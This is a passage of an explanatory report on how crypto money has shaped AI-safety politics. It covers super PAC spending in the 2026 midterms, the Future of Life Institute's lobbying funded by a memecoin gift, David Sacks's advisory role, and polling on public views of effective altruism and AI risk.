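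Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of supporting rules that would help its business. That suspicion is reasonable, since safety rules that Anthropic already follows would cost its rivals more. But some of the individual donors worked elsewhere, including at Google DeepMind and the University of California, and it is less clear what they would gain from Anthropic's success.

### Alex Bores's primary

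Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and former software engineer who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which makes large AI companies report on their safeguards against disasters that could injure more than 50 people. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law.

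The attack followed Fairshake's pattern. Some of the advertisements criticised Bores for working at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, although Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, had co-founded the company. Bores said he had quit over its immigration enforcement work.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Public First supplied most of the $19 million, with estimates of its share ranging from $13 million (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*) to $15 million.

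Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, pledged another $3.5 million for Bores. He said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who supported regulation. Ripple had helped fund Fairshake a few years earlier, and Larsen's pledge was meant to protect Bores from groups that imitated Fairshake. Larsen has also invested in Anthropic, which may explain his choice better than his crypto wealth does.

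Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Before the vote, Carson had said, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

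One race isn't enough to tell whether the attack hurt Bores or helped him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI-safety advocacy group Encode, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash took him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, but Bores certainly became much better known. The attack may have made him a serious candidate by bringing him publicity and $19 million, and the advertisements may still have cost him votes. The attack's effect is also hard to separate from the help Lasher got from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who gave $10 million, and from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who supported Lasher and had once employed him.

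Politicians elsewhere may have cared more about what happened to Bores than about why he lost. A legislator in another state could conclude that writing an AI bill draws $8 million in attacks, or that it draws $19 million in support. Fairshake's threat was much simpler in 2024 because it had no comparable opponent.

### The November results

The AI groups were cautious after New York. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres.

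Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had a little over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

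Public First had losses too. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, win his primary, but he lost in November. It did better in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican it had opposed. Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

The crypto industry's own losses were much larger. Fairshake's network and its allies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. A Fairshake spokesman still claimed victory in 86 of 93 races (92%).

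That figure is weak evidence that Fairshake's money won races. A super PAC that backed 80 candidates with a 98% chance of winning and 20 with a 50% chance should expect about 88 wins even if its money had no effect. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and ten of the 18 competitive ones, including primaries. About half its money backed candidates who lost.

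The losses don't prove that the money was useless either. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so anyone who had backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly. Brown might have won by more without the $64 million spent against him. A better test would compare each result with a forecast made just before the spending began, but it would still miss any legislator who quietly dropped a bill to avoid being attacked.

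Still, the election results make the threat less credible. The crypto industry spent more against Brown in 2026 than in 2024 and got a worse result, which suggests that the national mood mattered more than the advertisements. AI companies also face more public distrust than Fairshake did. Most voters had no opinion about crypto, so they had no reason to punish a candidate for taking its money, but in a March NBC News poll, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. However, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in importance in research that Rogelberg cites, so it probably decided few votes outside places where people were fighting over data centres.

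### FLI in Brussels and Washington

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a charity, so American law forbids it to support or oppose candidates, but it can lobby for laws and run public campaigns. The link to crypto money is much clearer for this work than for the super PACs. Nearly all of FLI's budget still comes from the Shiba Inu coins that Buterin gave it in 2021, so that gift also funds nearly all of its political work.

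The amount FLI spends on lobbying is harder to determine. The EU's lobbying register asks non-profits that don't represent commercial interests for their total budget and main funders, but not for a separate lobbying figure. In the United States, many charities choose a formula that limits their lobbying to 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity reaches that maximum when it spends $17 million, as FLI did in 2024. If FLI uses this formula, its lobbying was limited to about 6% of its budget that year. The $1 million maximum is about an eighth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores alone.

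The limit doesn't cover campaigns that educate the public without asking people to support a particular bill. FLI organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A letter costs little to publish, though paid staff can help by finding famous signatories and answering journalists. These campaigns have probably given FLI more influence than its lobbying has.

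FLI's most important work in Brussels concerned the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as choosing job applicants. FLI argued that the law should also cover general-purpose systems, which have no single use. The final law, in 2024, put duties on the companies that make general-purpose systems.

In March 2024, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a little-known group pushing for strict AI rules, had received more than $660 million from one crypto donor. The size of the 2021 memecoin gift makes it easy to understand why someone might suspect that it bought that policy. FLI's revenue in 2020 was less than $500,000, too little to pay for sustained campaigns in two capitals.

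FLI replies that Buterin has no role in its decisions. His public criticism of its campaigning in March 2026 supports this, since a donor who controlled FLI could have told it to stop. FLI was also campaigning on AI years before the gift. ChatGPT came out during the AI Act negotiations, giving European lawmakers an obvious reason to regulate general-purpose systems regardless of FLI's campaigning.

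The evidence therefore supports a weaker charge, that the windfall paid for a permanent lobby for views FLI already held and made those views much harder for lawmakers to miss. It also left FLI answerable to hardly anyone. FLI could carry on after its largest donor objected, whereas an ordinary campaign group loses donations if its supporters think it has gone wrong.

### David Sacks

In December 2024, Trump chose David Sacks to advise him on both crypto and AI policy. Sacks had been an executive at PayPal with Peter Thiel and then started Craft Ventures, a venture firm that invested in both industries.

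Sacks helped deliver most of what the crypto industry had asked for. In January 2025 Trump forbade federal agencies to create their own digital dollar and set up a working group on crypto rules, with Sacks in charge. In March the government established a reserve of bitcoin it had seized from criminals. The stablecoin law followed in July.

Sacks also disliked regulation of AI, but he had less success on this issue in Congress. He helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for faster data centre construction and fewer rules, and he supported selling more American AI chips abroad. He also wanted to stop states from making their own AI laws, but the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't cancel a state law by itself.

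Sacks often attacked effective altruists. He argued that a few billionaires from the movement had paid for a network of organisations to frighten people about AI, and that their real aim was central control. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which is Andreessen's argument about Baptists and bootleggers with Anthropic as the bootlegger. Sacks was right that a few donors fund much of AI safety, but his theory doesn't easily explain why so many Republican state legislators, who owe nothing to those donors, also wanted AI laws.

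Sacks also had conflicts of interest. Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule if it considers the interest too small to affect their judgement. Sacks received a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that June. According to the first waiver, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in crypto investments, at least $85 million of it his. That was a serious sacrifice if he expected prices to rise. But The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article and said he had followed the ethics rules.

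The sales make it unlikely that he took the job to push up the price of his own tokens. His remaining investments are harder to rule out as a motive, because a policy of building faster with fewer rules would help hundreds of AI start-ups, and nobody outside the government could check how much each stake was worth to him.

Sacks was a special government employee, a part-time status that allows 130 days of work a year. He left the AI and crypto post in March 2026, after using up his days, and became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council can only recommend policies. Its members include Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of Coinbase and Paradigm.

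## Has the link with crypto changed how the public sees AI safety?

The link with crypto has probably done little to change what most Americans think about AI safety, because few of them know about the link. Americans have become more worried about AI since FTX collapsed. The collapse did more damage inside effective altruism, where many people lost trust in their leaders, and it gave critics in politics and the press an easy way to attack AI safety.

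### How the press tells the story

Some articles present AI safety as a cause that a convicted fraudster supported. In June 2024 The Guardian reported on the FTX estate's claim against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The headline called Lightcone "a group with racist ties" because of speakers at conferences in its Berkeley hotel. Readers who had never heard of LessWrong would have associated it with racism and fraud.

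Others describe AI safety as a billionaires' project. In July 2023 The Washington Post wrote about a "billionaire-backed movement" that was recruiting students at Stanford and other elite universities to prevent an AI catastrophe. This description doesn't depend on crypto, since Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's biggest donor, got rich from Facebook. Politico told a similar story about crypto money in its 2024 article on the $660 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received.

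A third kind of article treats AI as the latest hype from people who used to sell crypto. In May 2024 Julia Angwin argued in The New York Times that AI companies had exaggerated what their products could do. She quoted Molly White, a critic of crypto, who felt much the same way about AI as about blockchains. Angwin didn't think AI was in "cryptocurrency territory", where hype had been a cover for crimes.

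The newest version of the story makes Sam Bankman-Fried look far-sighted. In a November 2026 interview with The New York Times, for example, he criticised the sale of his Anthropic shares. But he bought those shares with his customers' money, and choosing a valuable AI company doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

These examples show that people tell each story, but not how common each one is. Critics may also need the crypto link less now, because Anthropic is a much better target than FTX for anyone who thinks AI safety is a cover for making money. Six days after Anthropic's listing, d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, contrasted the company's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with its trillion-dollar share sale.

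### *The Altruists*

Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, on the same day that Anthropic's shares began trading. Barack and Michelle Obama were executive producers. Its creator, Graham Moore, based it loosely on reporting in New York magazine and made it mostly a love story. The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026) quotes a character as saying that "going all in every time is the mathematically optimal strategy", a fair caricature of how Bankman-Fried talked about bets.

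Reviewers of the Netflix series *The Altruists* mostly argued about the romance. Berman (2026), in *The Altruists Rewrites the FTX Collapse as an Implausible Dangerous Liaisons*, thought the retelling was bizarre. The A.V. Club's *Netflix’s The Altruists is a tech-world nightmare trapped inside a romantic snoozer* (2026) called the relationship arguably the least interesting part of the case. TV Guide's *The Altruists Review* (2026) was much more favorable, giving the series 8.9 out of 10.

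None of these reviews mentions AI in its headline or summary. The A.V. Club names the water crisis and animal rights among the causes that bring the couple together. In *The Altruists movie review & film summary*, Tallerico (2026) thought effective altruism was the most interesting thing about the series. He wanted it to explore what moral boundaries people will cross if they believe they are making money for a good cause, but found the writers "barely interested". He also compared it with *Artificial*, a film about Sam Altman, without mentioning that Bankman-Fried had paid for AI-safety work or invested in Anthropic.

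People in crypto complained more about effective altruism than about AI. Roberts (2026), in *Obamas' Netflix drama 'The Altruists' turns Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud into a love story*, quotes Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, objecting that the series blamed pressure from Binance founder Changpeng Zhao instead of the "effective altruist ethos". Roberts found no evidence that Zhao had threatened the show's central couple as he does on screen. But Wilson isn't neutral, since his firm trades crypto and the industry looks better if Bankman-Fried's philosophy was the problem. Other critics suspected a political motive, because Bankman-Fried had given heavily to Democrats.

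So a viewer might well distrust effective altruists afterwards but is much less likely to connect the fraud with AI. The effect on national opinion would be small either way. If 20 million American adults watched the series and a tenth of them then thought less of AI safety, those 2 million people would be less than 1% of American adults.

### Bankman-Fried's money in newsrooms

Bankman-Fried also put money into general news organisations, through his family foundation or as a personal investment.

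| Organisation | Promised | Received before the collapse | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Perfect, at Vox | Grant for a 2023 reporting project, no sum in Vox's notice | Not stated | Vox put the project on hold |
| ProPublica | $5 million | About $1.6 million | ProPublica said it would return the money |
| The Intercept | $4 million | $500,000 | The rest never came |
| Semafor | Investment of about $10 million | About $10 million | Semafor planned to buy him out, set the money aside and found new investors |

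The money for ProPublica and The Intercept was meant for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, so it can't have paid for much coverage of AI. Vox's Future Perfect is more relevant, but it had covered AI risk and effective altruism since 2018, when it started with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. Bankman-Fried probably chose it because it already wrote about subjects he cared about.

There is no documented case of this money changing an article. Vox, The Intercept and Semafor told readers about it, whereas the chief executive of The Block hid that Alameda had lent him money. Kelsey Piper also published messages in Future Perfect that badly harmed Bankman-Fried. That is only moderate evidence of independence, because he was already disgraced and had no more money to give. A donor's influence is most likely to take the form of articles that are never assigned while he is still rich,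 and those are almost impossible to count.

Newspapers that had taken no money from Sam Bankman-Fried could also be gentle with him. Many readers thought The New York Times went easy on him in a long article published a few days after FTX's bankruptcy. His story, of a young billionaire who wore shorts and promised to give everything away, appealed to the press, and this probably helped him more than his grants did.

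### Is AI hype like crypto hype?

In June 2023, Amy Castor and David Gerard, who had spent years writing about crypto frauds, published a post titled "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI". They argued that venture capitalists whose crypto investments had crashed needed something new to sell. Critics of AI companies often add that warnings about extinction are good advertising because they imply that the product is very powerful.

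White's version, in her April 2024 essay "AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?", was more careful. She had found AI tools handy for proofreading and small programming tasks. She thought they were more widely useful than blockchains, but that their benefits were modest compared with their drawbacks, which included huge energy use and large amounts of low-quality writing.

The comparison between crypto and AI fits investors well. Andreessen Horowitz has opened its crypto fund to AI, bitcoin miners rent their buildings to AI companies, and Altman co-founded both OpenAI and a crypto project that scans people's irises. Promoters of both technologies also tell people that the change is inevitable and that anyone who doesn't get in early will be left behind.

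The comparison between AI and crypto is much weaker for their products. Suppose Priya pays $20 a month for an AI tool that saves her two hours of work. She benefits even if nobody else subscribes. If she spends the $20 on a memecoin, she makes money only if someone later pays more for it.

People's behaviour reflects this difference. According to the Pew Research Center, 16% of American adults had invested in, traded or used crypto by 2021, and 17% had by 2024. The share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025.

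AI's abilities are also easier to check than a promise about future prices. AI agents can break into copies of real smart contracts, and unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. White was writing before these results. Marketing can't make a failed hack succeed or make a faulty proof pass a computer's check. AI shares could still be badly overpriced even if the technology is useful, just as British investors lost fortunes on useful railways in the 1840s.

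The comparison with crypto fits AI safety worst of all. Marc Andreessen, whose firm raised billions of dollars for crypto and now for AI, dismisses the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon, who shares that fear, gave up stock options when he left Anthropic. It is hard to see how an AI company benefits when a researcher quits and asks the whole industry to slow down, even if it may benefit when its chief executive calls its product frighteningly powerful.

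The evidence of AI's abilities shows that it isn't as useless as most crypto tokens. If it were, AI-safety advocates would be wrong, because a feeble system couldn't take over the world. But this evidence doesn't show that people will lose control of AI.

### Who has heard of effective altruism?

Americans often tell pollsters that they have heard of effective altruism when they haven't. The research group Rethink Priorities therefore asks people who claim to know the term to explain it in their own words. It also asks about made-up terms, and in 2025, 8% of people claimed to have heard of one called "Globally Neutral Advocacy".

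| Survey of US adults | Claimed to know effective altruism | Estimate after checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before FTX's collapse, 6,130 people | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 1% to 3% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | Under 1% to 2% |
| February to April 2025, about 5,600 people | 12% | Under 1% to 2% |

The figures for 2023 and earlier come from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, which criticises a YouGov poll that put awareness at 22% without such checks. The ranges reflect looser and stricter ways of marking answers. The checks varied, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there is no sign that the scandal made effective altruism famous.

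Most people who know about it like it. In 2025, between 65% and 70% of them had a positive opinion and 20% to 28% a negative one. About seven months earlier, *Pulse 2024* found 51% positive and 38% negative among people who passed the strict test. Despite this difference, Rethink Priorities found no reliable change. The samples are tiny. If 1% of 5,600 people pass the test, the result depends on 56 people, and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

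FTX seems to have hurt effective altruism's reputation among people who know about both. In the 2025 survey, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. The scandal may explain the gap, but people who follow financial news may also be more sceptical of idealistic movements. A comparison of this kind can't separate the two explanations.

Most students were also unaware of the scandal, or at least didn't mention it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 round-up, reports on interviews at universities in the months after the collapse. Of 233 students who had come across effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. A reader of the round-up pointed out that this probably misses some people who thought less of the movement because of FTX, since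 nobody asked whether they had concerns.

These surveys put a rough limit on how much the scandal could have changed public opinion through effective altruism. If 2% of adults know what the movement is, and FTX turned all of them against AI safety, a national poll would move by two points. Some people might connect Bankman-Fried with AI without having heard of effective altruism, but the share of adults who had heard of FTX fell from 19% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while the share who had heard of OpenAI rose to 62%.

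### Worry about AI

Americans became more worried about AI in the year after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In Pew surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. If the scandal had discredited warnings about AI, we might expect that share to have fallen.

The obvious cause of the jump is ChatGPT, which came out two weeks before the December survey and reached many more people over the following months. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* that the share of people more concerned than excited was again 52% in Pew's latest survey, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser compared five surveys with different wording because he distrusts any single question, and all five found more people negative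 than positive.

Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that Americans were more worried about AI in 2025 than in 2023, but hardly more than in 2024, and that 56% still worried only a little or not at all. They didn't see a conflict between the dangers that AI safety groups talk about and problems such as bias and privacy, and people who worried about one tended to worry about the other. Speeding up AI was much less popular than any of the statements about risk.

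Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

FTX could explain some of this split, because Bankman-Fried was a well-known Democratic donor and conservatives may have been quicker to distrust his causes. But most of the change was among liberals, and there are better explanations for that. Donald Trump's administration has promoted AI and attacked its critics, and many technology executives have supported him.

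Polls in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation, found large majorities worried about human survival:

- Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure of 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which was probably describing the same poll, noted that it followed warnings from people in the industry.
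- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. People were even more worried about humans using AI to hurt each other.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The questions differed, so the gap between 63% and 73% doesn't mean anyone changed their mind during the month. These polls also can't show how much the resignations mattered, because job losses and data centres were in the news too.

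Still, most Americans now support rules that AI-safety groups have wanted for years, though hardly any could explain the movement that funded much of the work behind those rules. Support might have been higher without FTX. No one seems to have tested this, but a pollster could do so by telling a random half of respondents that Bankman-Fried had funded AI-safety groups and then asking everyone about AI rules. With 1,000 people in each half, the poll would probably detect a difference of six points or more.

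### Journalists and officials

National polls are poor evidence of what the few thousand people who write AI laws or report on them think. These people are far more likely than other Americans to know about both FTX and effective altruism, so the scandal could have affected their views much more. The 2023 round-up mentions second-hand claims that people who worked in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX.

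Crypto money drew suspicion in politics even before FTX collapsed. In early 2022 a super PAC funded mainly by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on AI policy and was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn campaigned largely on preventing pandemics. Local reporters and rival candidates kept asking why a crypto billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about the seat, and Flynn lost the Democratic primary with about 18% of the vote.

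In 2024 the US government was about to appoint Paul Christiano, a leading AI-safety researcher, to its new AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat reported that some staff at NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, were threatening to resign because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. They reportedly objected to his beliefs rather than to any link with crypto. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Christiano got the job.

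Officials also had reasons besides FTX to distrust effective altruists. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, many journalists blamed board members with ties to the movement. The firing probably mattered more to people in AI policy than the failure of a crypto exchange, because it directly affected the world's most famous AI company. David Sacks attacked the movement's billionaires as a group, but he could have made the same argument about Moskovitz alone.

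The FTX scandal gave people who already opposed AI regulation a memorable example, but it is much harder to find an official who supported regulation and then changed sides because of it. There are no surveys of officials or journalists from before and after the collapse, so the evidence doesn't support putting a number on the effect.

### The movement's own members

Effective altruists were the most affected. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities surveyed them about the FTX collapse. About half said it had made them concerned about the movement's leaders, central organisations or culture, and more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction with the movement both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% gave a higher one. Most of the declines were a single point out of ten.

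Average satisfaction stayed fairly high, but a survey of members misses people who were disappointed enough to leave. Satisfaction also didn't recover quickly. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, found that it averaged 6.99 just after the collapse and 6.77 about a year later. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?*, compiled measures of donations, attitudes and participation and found a clear decline in several of them.

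Losing a donor who had been expected to give the movement billions would have caused some of this even without the fraud. AI safety was better protected than effective altruism as a whole, because researchers could stop calling themselves effective altruists and keep doing the same work. Many more people also wanted to join the field after ChatGPT was released.

### How money shapes a research field

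Funding can affect how the public sees AI safety even if the public never learns who paid. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined how people enter the field and decide what to believe, looking at online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and have produced a community whose moral convictions are hard to separate from its claims about AI.

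A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from a charity and win a prize for an essay about it. A few years later she might judge a later round of the competition. If the same few donors pay for all of this, people who share the donors' assumptions will find it easier to stay in the field than people who don't, even if nobody is censored.

The FTX Future Fund's AI contest shows how this could happen and how funders can try to prevent it. The contest offered to pay for arguments that AI was either more or less dangerous than the fund believed. But the fund also chose the questions, so people who thought it was silly to estimate the probability of an AI takeover had little to submit.

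Ahmed and her co-authors describe how the community works but don't measure how far funding has changed anyone's conclusions. Measuring that would be difficult because people already worried about AI are more likely to apply for the money. Many scientific fields also depend on a few funders and train the people who will later judge their work. These conditions are a more serious concern in AI safety because researchers can't yet check predictions about superintelligence against experience, so they rely more on each other's judgement.

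Crypto paid for only part of this system, and its share has fallen. But reporters who need someone to explain whether AI could kill everyone often call a person whose training or salary one of these donors funded. Memecoin money can therefore affect what people read about AI, even if they have never heard of Buterin.
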